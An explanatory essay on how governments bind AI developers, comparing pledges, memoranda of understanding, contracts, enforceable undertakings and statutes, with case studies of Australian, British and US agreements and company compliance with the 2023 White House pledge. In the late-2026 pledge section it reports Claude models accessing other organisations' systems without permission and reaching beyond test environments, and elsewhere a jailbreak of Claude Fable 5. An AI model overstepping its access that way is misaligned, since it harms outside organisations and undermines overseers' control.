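# Negotiated agreements versus legislation for binding AI developers

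## What makes an obligation binding

Governments constrain AI developers, the companies that train and release their own AI models, mainly by negotiating promises with them or enacting laws. A negotiated commitment is any promise a company makes to a government after bargaining, whatever its legal force, from a few lines on a website to a signed document that a judge will enforce. A law applies to a company whether or not the company agreed to it. Much of the bargaining so far has involved "frontier" developers, which make the most capable models, and much of it has concerned officials' access to models for testing before public release.

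Negotiated agreements and legislation both have to hold a company to something it might later prefer not to do. A developer can easily agree to let officials test a model when the release is a year away. Keeping that commitment is much harder when a rival has just launched something better, which is when it matters whether the obligation is binding.

### Five instruments, in order of legal force

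The weakest instrument is the public pledge, which companies usually make jointly and which creates no legal duty. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made one at the White House in July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the announcement contained no terms on enforcement or compliance.

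A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of shared intentions between two parties, usually without legal effect. It adds a specific counterparty with a reason to notice when the company does not deliver. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses memoranda to settle who is responsible for what, treats them as non-binding and commits no money through them. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI used memoranda to agree to give the US government's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to their models.

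A document's title is weak evidence of whether it is binding. *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, by the US State Department's treaty lawyers, warns that the United States has signed memoranda of understanding that it considers fully binding. It advises negotiators who want a non-binding text to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and to consider adding an explicit disclaimer. Governments also interpret verbs differently. British drafters replace "shall" with "will" when they want no legal effect, according to a Council of Europe table of treaty terms, but the American lawyers advise against "will" because it leaves the matter in doubt.

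Law professor Duncan Hollis wrote *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (2020), a set of guidelines for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States. Hollis found that governments and courts use two tests to decide whether an agreement is binding. Some ask what the parties intended. Others look at the text, subject and context, and give no separate weight to what one side says it meant. The tests usually give the same result, but they can differ when a text that uses "shall" throughout comes with statements that nobody meant to be bound. Hollis advises stating in the document whether it is binding.

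Those guidelines concern agreements between states. For a document between a government and a company, the question is whether it is a contract, and courts look at similar clues. In 1924 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a distribution deal for carbon paper in which the parties pledged themselves "honourably" and outside the jurisdiction of the courts. The Lords held that the deal was not a contract, but that the individual orders placed and accepted under it were. Similarly, a memorandum between a government and an AI developer could be unenforceable while a confidentiality or access agreement made under it is enforceable.

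A contract is a promise for which the law gives a remedy if it is broken. *Introduction to Contract Law*, a textbook chapter, takes roughly this definition from the Restatement, the standard American summary of contract law. In common-law countries a contract also requires consideration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* (2015) explains as the rule that each side must give its promise in return for the other's. A company that offers early access and gets nothing in return has probably not made a contract.

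An enforceable undertaking is a negotiated promise to a public authority that already holds a legal power it can use if the company breaks the promise. Australia's communications regulator defines one as "a negotiated binding agreement" that it can enforce in court (ACMA, *Regulatory guide No 1 Enforceable undertakings*, 2023). Unlike a party to a contract, the regulator gets its remedies from a statute, and it keeps its other powers. Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, refuses any term that would limit its right to sue later (ACCC, 2024). The ACCC also settles some cases by exchanging letters, which no court will enforce, according to an OECD paper on Australian practice.

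Finally, a statute, a law passed by a legislature, binds everyone it describes, whether or not they consent. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies even to developers that lobbied against it.

### Voluntary to enter, voluntary to keep

People call many of these arrangements "voluntary", which can mean that a company is free to decide whether to make a promise (voluntary to enter) or free to drop it afterwards (voluntary to keep). A pledge is normally voluntary in both senses.

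Companies can choose whether to enter a contract or give an undertaking, but they are bound once they do. A party to a contract is liable for breach even if it took every reasonable care to perform. The ACCC cannot make a company offer an undertaking, but once it has accepted one, the company can withdraw or change it only with the ACCC's consent. A statute applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and the company can avoid it only through exit, meaning leaving the market, withholding the product or moving. For a negotiated promise, exit also includes refusing to sign.

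A company may agree to be bound because others are then more willing to rely on its promises. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observed that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A borrower who cannot be held to repayment, for example, will struggle to find a lender. Similarly, a developer that wants something valuable from a government, such as a large purchase or a lawmaker's decision to drop a bill, may get it only by offering a promise that the government can rely on.

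### Four questions to ask of any obligation

Whether an obligation binds comes down to four questions:

1. Is there a legal duty?
2. Can someone go to court, or otherwise act, when the company breaks it?
3. Does a breach cost the company more than compliance?
4. Does the duty survive a change of mind by either side?

Enforcing an obligation is harder than drafting it, because someone must have the right to act, the will to act, and a way of finding out about a breach. Schelling stressed the last of these. A promise to boost exports "as much as possible" is nearly impossible to check, so he suggested writing bargains in terms of things both sides can see, even when those are not quite what they care about. A deadline of "thirty days before release" is fairly easy to check because everyone can see a release date, but "meaningful cooperation on safety" gives the parties nothing comparable to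 observe.

The third question is about sanctions, meaning whatever loss the company suffers for a breach: a fine, a court order, a blocked service, a lost contract. In simple terms, a sanction deters when

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the company actually suffers the sanction, *S* is the sanction's size and *G* is what the company gains by breaking its word. A large fine that no one ever collects fails this test. So does a certain fine that is smaller than the gain.

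The fourth question applies to governments as much as to companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. A president can revoke a predecessor's order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature. However, an executive that dislikes a statute can still enforce it weakly.

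### One promise, five ways

Suppose a company promises to give a state testing body access to each new model 30 days before release, but releases one to the public only 10 days after handing it over. Suppose also that launching 20 days early is worth $50 million to the company. These figures are invented.

If the promise was a public pledge, nobody can sue on the pledge itself. The testing body can complain in public, and journalists can embarrass the company. The remaining route is consumer protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business conduct. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) that this covers broken AI pledges. There was precedent, since the FTC had already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs for data from Europe.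 State authorities have nearly identical powers.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but deception law is an awkward fit for safety pledges. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* sets out the test: whether a material statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Few people choose a chatbot because officials had thirty days to test it instead of ten. A company that quietly edits the pledge on its website before breaking it is in a stronger position still. Much also depends on how willing the FTC is to bring such cases. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on a different concern, AI companies that steer their systems' answers toward undisclosed ends. Holland & Knight (2026) connects the agency's approach to a White House aim of limiting enforcement theories that might impede AI innovation, while keeping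 the power to police deceptive marketing. Even a successful deception case would not restore the twenty days of testing that officials lost.

If a company breaks a promise made in a memorandum, the testing body can stop cooperating. That hurts the company if it wanted something from the relationship, such as the body's expertise or endorsement. Schelling thought that many agreements are enforceable only because cheating would destroy the prospect of future deals. A court is unlikely to enforce the promise, though American courts sometimes do so without a full contract, under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, if the other side predictably relied on the promise and only enforcement would avoid injustice. A testing body that had hired staff and rented computers because of the memorandum could try this argument, but a disclaimer in the text would probably defeat it.

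A contract lets the government sue, but it may win little. The usual remedy is enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the contract had been performed. Because a government testing body sells nothing, a judge may struggle to find much loss from twenty missed days of testing unless the contract sets a figure. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, known as liquidated damages. At $1 million for each missing day, the company would owe $20 million and still be $30 million better off. Contract law lets it keep that difference, a result that lawyers call efficient breach. The government can't simply set a ruinous figure, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish.

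In rare cases a court can order a party to do what it promised, typically when money would not make up the loss, as Justia's *Contract Law FAQs* explains. Pre-release testing looks like a good candidate, but the order has to come before the model is released on day 10. After that, a judge might order the company to take down a model that runs on its own servers. If the company has published the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, other people will already have copies. The testing body therefore needs to learn of the planned release by about day 8 and reach a judge by day 9, which makes a contractual requirement to give notice of the release date more important than it looks.

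If a company breaches an enforceable undertaking, an Australian court can order it to comply, to compensate anyone who suffered loss, and to pay up to the whole financial benefit it gained from the breach. That last order can recover the $30 million that contract law leaves with the company. But taking away the gain only returns the company to where it started. If it thinks the chance of such an order is 80%, it expects to lose $40 million against a gain of $50 million, so it may still breach unless the court's other orders or the regulator's remaining powers deter it. The ACCC may accept undertakings only on matters connected with its existing powers and functions. A testing institute with no statutory powers would have no basis for accepting one, even from a willing company.

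A statute would let the regulator act on day 10 without having to show that the company had made a promise. The legislature can set the fine at any level. At $150 million, even a one-in-two chance of paying gives an expected loss of $75 million, and releasing early no longer makes sense. Rivals face the same thirty-day wait, which weakens the company's excuse that competition forced it to release early. But a statute that sets a small fine, or names a regulator with no staff, can be weaker on penalties and enforcement than a well-drafted contract.

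### The American version of the example

A real counterpart to the example is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told US agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain advanced models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that allowed ten would be within the wording. The period is also measured to the release to those partners, not to the public launch. Another clause rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI said within days that it would comply.

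The answer to the first question is plainly no. The second is hard for outsiders to judge because the administration finished the framework in August but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The answer to the third may be different. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that companies were pitching safety measures to keep getting federal contracts. A developer that earns large sums from the government may find losing a contract worse than any fine. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the policy writer Adam Conner even called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. An agreement can have practical force without legal force, but here the practical force depends on officials who can tighten or relax it without anyone else's approval.

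### Who is on the other side

In a bilateral agreement, one government and one company can fit the terms to the company's products and keep them confidential, and each can withhold something if the other defaults. A pledge with many signatories treats rivals alike, which makes it easier for each to accept a delay, but its wording is usually vaguer because every signatory has to agree to it. In the 2023 White House pledge, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any released at the time.

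It also matters which government is asking. A company's home state, where it is based, can reach its headquarters, executives and bank accounts. A host state, where it only has users or facilities, can reach a local office or data centre, if there is one, and can block the service for its own residents. If the thirty-day promise is in a contract with a host state, a company that breaks it on day 10 may have nothing there for a court to seize. The company can also comply in the easiest way, by launching everywhere else first. The home state may even block the promise. Conner lists, among the unanswered questions about the American framework, whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

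## Memoranda of understanding between governments and AI companies

Australia and the United Kingdom have signed memoranda of understanding with frontier model developers and published the texts. The United States has testing agreements with more companies, but the public knows their terms mostly from press releases. The published memoranda are short, and the verb in each clause is a good guide to how much the company has promised.

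### Australia and Anthropic

On 1 April 2026 Australia's industry and science minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum tied to the government's National AI Plan. Many clauses in the published text (Australian Government, 2026) depend grammatically on clause 1.4, in which the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts in the following ways". Clause 2.1, on safety, has no main verb and lists "exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute. It gives no date, no minimum number of exchanges and no right to test a model.

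Where Anthropic itself is the subject, the verbs range from firm to very loose:

- Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure developers (clause 3.3).
- It "will promote and support" skills development for workers (5.2).
- It "intends to take steps towards" benefits for local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure (5.2).
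- It "will also explore" opportunities to expand in Australia and to work with research institutions (2.2).
- It "welcomes opportunities to engage" with the government on energy planning (3.2).

Three of these clauses use "will", but how much each commits the company to depends more on the verb that follows. A company can satisfy "will explore" by holding a meeting and then deciding against the idea, and it is hard to imagine what would count as failing to "promote and support" skills. "Will align" is easier to check, because someone could compare Anthropic's conduct with expectations the government set out separately. However, that clause concerns data centres rather than models, and it has little to apply to until the company runs something in Australia. When it signed, Anthropic was still preparing to open a Sydney office and "exploring" data centre investments.

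In the closing clause, Australia and Anthropic call their memorandum "a statement of intent" that "is not intended to have legal effect". They add that it gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, leaves Australia free to deal with other companies, and commits neither side to future arrangements. Even without the disclaimer, a court would struggle to find a contract, because Australia promises almost nothing in return. The memorandum allows for separate arrangements on specific topics, which could be binding if the parties wrote them that way.

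Anthropic's announcement made firmer commitments than the memorandum it signed with Australia. The company said it would share findings on emerging model capabilities and risks, take part in joint safety and security evaluations, and share data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models. The memorandum refers to the index but does not mention joint evaluations. Promises made only in the announcement are public pledges, which the company can revise alone. The most concrete benefit Australia received that day, AUD 3 million in Claude credits split among four Australian research institutions, was also in the announcement but not the memorandum.

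Australia was also not quite ready to make use of the safety promises. Eight weeks later, when Australia signed a separate memorandum with the UK, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the Australian AI Safety Institute as "currently being established".

### The UK's three memoranda

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The parties describe all three as voluntary and not legally binding, unlike California's memorandum with OpenAI, which carries legal consequences. The three differ most in what they offer the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

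Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. This is a modest promise, but because the collaboration already existed, both sides would notice if it stopped.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks", which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards. The sections on public services and data centres are worded similarly, so OpenAI could do none of the listed things and still comply with the wording.

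The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has the strongest wording on access, with Google DeepMind "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". The parties do not define "priority", which could mean access before the public, access before other governments or faster replies to emails. They also leave open how long before a release the access starts and whether AISI gets versions without safeguards. The memorandum is the only one of the three with a fixed term, 36 months, though either side could stop cooperating earlier without legal consequences.

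Some of the AI Security Institute's access to AI companies predates these memoranda. When the institute announced a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind, in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it said the two had already worked together for two years, including on testing frontier models. The OpenAI memorandum likewise refers to expanding an existing partnership. The memoranda mostly recorded relationships that officials and researchers had already built, but they may make those relationships harder to drop quietly when staff or ministers change.

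What the companies gain is harder to see, because none of the three texts ties participation to procurement. The memorandum between DSIT and Google DeepMind is the most explicit, stating that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for government work. But DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic described the project as building on its memorandum, which had mentioned online public services as an area to explore. Although this isn't evidence of favouritism, it suggests why a company would sign a document that promises it nothing, since a working relationship with a ministry is useful to a firm that sells to ministries.

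### The American testing agreements

The American agreements are narrower than the British and Australian ones and more useful to a tester. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of the standards agency NIST, signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute "to receive access to major new models" before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST did not say what made a model "major", how many days of access the institute would get, or what would happen if a company ignored a suggestion.

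NIST tied the agreements to President Biden's 2023 executive order and to the White House pledge of the same year. After President Trump revoked that order, his administration turned the institute into CAISI. CAISI kept the agreements but renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The 2024 announcement was about safety research. By 2026, NIST described the agreements' purpose as national security testing and listed understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the benefits.

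The reporting duty in Biden's order ended with the change of president, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) recounts, while the voluntary agreements continued. This is a limited point in favour of memoranda, since a duty in a statute would have been harder to remove. Neither side could have enforced the 2024 terms, and the agreements continued because the companies and the new officials both wanted testing to go on.

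CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, and that developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want these versions because they can learn little about whether a model could help with a cyberattack if it refuses to. Because such versions are sensitive, the fact that companies regularly share them is probably the best evidence that voluntary agreements can secure real access. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about threats.

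The figure of 40 includes assessments made after release as well as before, and the announcement did not list the models, the findings or the number of changes that companies made as a result. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The testing agreements did not prevent the pause, and they had never given the public a right to see results.

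### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Trump had signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. It asks developers for the voluntary review of up to 30 days; an earlier draft had asked for 90, as IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* noted. The text in the Federal Register also sets out the steps around that review:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities.
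2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to a covered model, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

Trump may not have had the power to impose the mandatory licensing he ruled out. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. The order calls for confidentiality protections but creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that lent the government a model could not sue under the order if there was a leak.

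The White House chose not to publish the framework that came out of the order, and only participating companies would see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order had classified the hacking test and the threshold but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official said the administration would not necessarily broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

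According to leaked details in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". The government must keep submitted models in high-security environments and log in detail who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product.

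The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. One argument for this is that the administration wants American open models to spread, and a review would slow them down. But published weights can't be recalled, so testing before release matters most for open models.

Secrecy makes it difficult to tell whether anyone is keeping to the arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies invited to the White House agreed to it, but that much of the industry does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information, as Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) described. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents,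 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

There seems to be no documented case of a developer releasing a model after skipping tests it had promised in one of these memoranda, but outsiders know so little about the terms that they would struggle to spot one. Two releases in June 2026 come closest to showing what happens when a government dislikes a launch.

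Days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, and Anthropic withdrew them from the public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the controls as arbitrary because they came after the launch and rested on no formal testing process or agreed thresholds.

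Anthropic had had a testing agreement with the US government since 2024, but the two sides still did not agree on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify stopping a release. One of Axios' sources thought an agreed way of grading jailbreaks might have prevented the export controls. That seems right, because an access agreement settles who can examine a model but not what anyone must do about the findings.

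The legal basis was also weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export-control law was a strained fit for the case. The government could have classified the models themselves as controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025.

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. It had been working with officials on the launch since before the action against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration asked it to start with a limited release, and on 26 June OpenAI opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without agency approval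 (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*). OpenAI said in a statement carried by The Journal that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It received the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July, although the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

OpenAI accepted a delay of about two weeks, though no document required it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* attributes this to the example made of Anthropic, and calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future model. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including its existing work with officials. Altman later called the process "very productive". Still, given the timing and the reported phone call, the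 threat was probably part of the reason.

By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* points out that a company faces no legally enforceable penalty for departing from the framework. Both descriptions are accurate because the pressure on companies comes from powers outside the framework, which in June turned out to include export controls as well as federal contracts. A company can't know in advance what will trigger these powers, and officials can use them against one developer but not its rival.

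### Access without control

On this record, memoranda and similar agreements are a reasonable way to give testers access to unreleased models. They are quick to sign and can be adjusted as the technology changes, and companies have shared things under them that they would probably have gone to court to withhold. They also establish contacts, so that people know whom to call when something goes wrong. A government with no AI law and no prospect of passing one soon gives up little by signing.

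The memoranda have not given any government a say in whether a model is released. CAISI can send a company feedback, but the company can launch anyway. To stop a launch, officials have to use some other power, as the Commerce Department did.

Coverage is another weakness, partly because the developers most willing to sign may be those that need the least oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the earlier agreements did not include every frontier company. Meta, for instance, is not among the five developers in NIST's announcements, although it signed the 2023 White House pledge.

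Access is useful only to the extent that the tester has the capacity to use it. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI plan. More staff would help CAISI at least as much as a better-drafted agreement.

A company's home government can also override its promises to host states. The Brennan Center (2026) described the June action over Fable 5 as a federal ban on its use by foreigners. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic was then just over ten weeks old, and it gave the Australian government no claim on the company or the US government. Two months later, when Axios asked whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners under the new framework, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply.

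## Public pledges and how far companies keep them

Companies with American testing agreements deal with officials who would notice if they stopped cooperating. Public pledges reach more companies, but often nobody is responsible for noticing when a company breaks one. Sixteen companies eventually joined the White House pledge of 2023, and twenty joined one begun at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Two more pledges followed in late 2026, one at the White House and one at Buckingham Palace.

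| Pledge | Companies | Easiest promise to check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Publishing a report with each significant new model | No one |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publishing a safety framework by February 2025 | No official body |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Having an external auditor and a board committee | An auditor that works with the company |
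| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No list of signatories | Almost nothing | No one |

### What the companies promised

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies made eight commitments. They agreed to test models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), work toward sharing information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

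Some pledges are specific, such as limiting access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, although only an insider could tell whether a company keeps that promise. Others are close to impossible to check, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

The White House commitments about particular models originally covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", giving GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover most flagship models that the leading companies have released since, but if the frontier moves with every launch, they don't cover a new model slightly weaker than a rival's best. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the White House changed the wording in September 2023,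 when eight more companies joined. The new wording covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. That brought in companies behind the frontier but still left out smaller versions of an existing flagship.

The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The Biden White House presented the commitments as a first step toward binding law. The text doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a European or Californian law has already ended part of its promise. President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel the pledge, but the administration that had promised to remind companies of it had left office.

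The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. It also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining its approach by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone can check whether it did. The promise not to deploy is weaker than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and can revise the thresholds later. Companies could also withhold details that were commercially sensitive or might increase risk. On the other hand, the signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and neither White House pledge has a signatory from either country.

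### The two pledges of late 2026

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, were not among them. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text, each company agreed to put in place four layers of controls:

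1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to make sure those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

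The part about hacking followed a series of incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that three of the six signatories had recently disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

The Joint Commitment is more specific than the 2023 pledge was about who inside a company is responsible. It has no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to deploy, and nothing in the reported text would require a company to delay a model that failed its audit. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants them to go to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The article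 also reports that the agreement includes no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse), citing Semafor, reports that the White House's AI task force and the companies have since agreed on deadlines. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators should be in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. It is unknown what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses these dates. The order is slightly odd, since the team that checks the controls is due a month before the controls. The deadlines still help, because by February 2027 anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor and committee members, and a refusal to answer would be informative.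 It will be much harder to find out how good the audits are.

The Dumfries House Principles are looser than any of the others. They came out of confidential talks that followed King Charles III's meeting with AI executives at Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September 2026. They are not a British government document. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions, published them, and its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system".

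It isn't clear that anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The foundation mentions only participants from those companies and others who contributed to the work, and Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the document has no list of signatories. A company that later acted against the principles could reasonably say that it had only attended the meetings.

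Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". The closest thing to a testable promise, in the notes under the headings, is that a person affected by a high-stakes decision in which AI plays a part, for instance about medical treatment or a court case, should have a human to appeal to. That is a sensible rule, but mostly hospitals and courts would have to follow it, rather than AI developers. Thesis9 thinks the principles will mainly be useful to campaigners and journalists, who can quote them back at the companies, which seems about right.

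### How 16 companies scored on the 2023 pledge

Only the 2023 White House commitments are old enough, and have been studied enough, to judge how well each company kept them. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the pledges, and checked all 16 companies against each one. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

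The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple was last with 13%, but it had joined only in July 2024 and had about five months to publish anything. Five companies scored 37%, including Inflection, one of the original seven. No company met every indicator.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the 16 scoring zero. The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, which can't be right. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could score 48 points in total. Eleven scored none and no company scored more than two, so the total is at most ten points, or 21%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two each. If the other two companies scored one each, the average is 16.7%, which matches the abstract.

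The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because many companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full credit. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, which is still the highest for any commitment. The four indicators involved are worth 13 percentage points of a company's overall score, so the automatic credit inflates those companies' overall scores and the 53% average.

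Results on sharing information also depended heavily on what counted as sharing. All 16 companies got the point for belonging to a forum where they could share information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and the evidence that they were keeping this public pledge was a bilateral agreement, the memorandum each signed with the institute in 2024.

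Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the July signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. That is plausible, and it is a reason not to credit the pledge with the scores. The study has no measurement from before July 2023, so a company that scored 80% might have done the same things without the pledge. Every company satisfied "report capabilities", which companies want to do anyway to sell their products.

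### Disclosure and conduct

The main objection to the study is that it measures what companies publish instead of what they do. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so a company with excellent security that discloses little would get the same zero as a company with no security at all. This matters most for model weights, because publishing details of how they are protected can help someone steal them.

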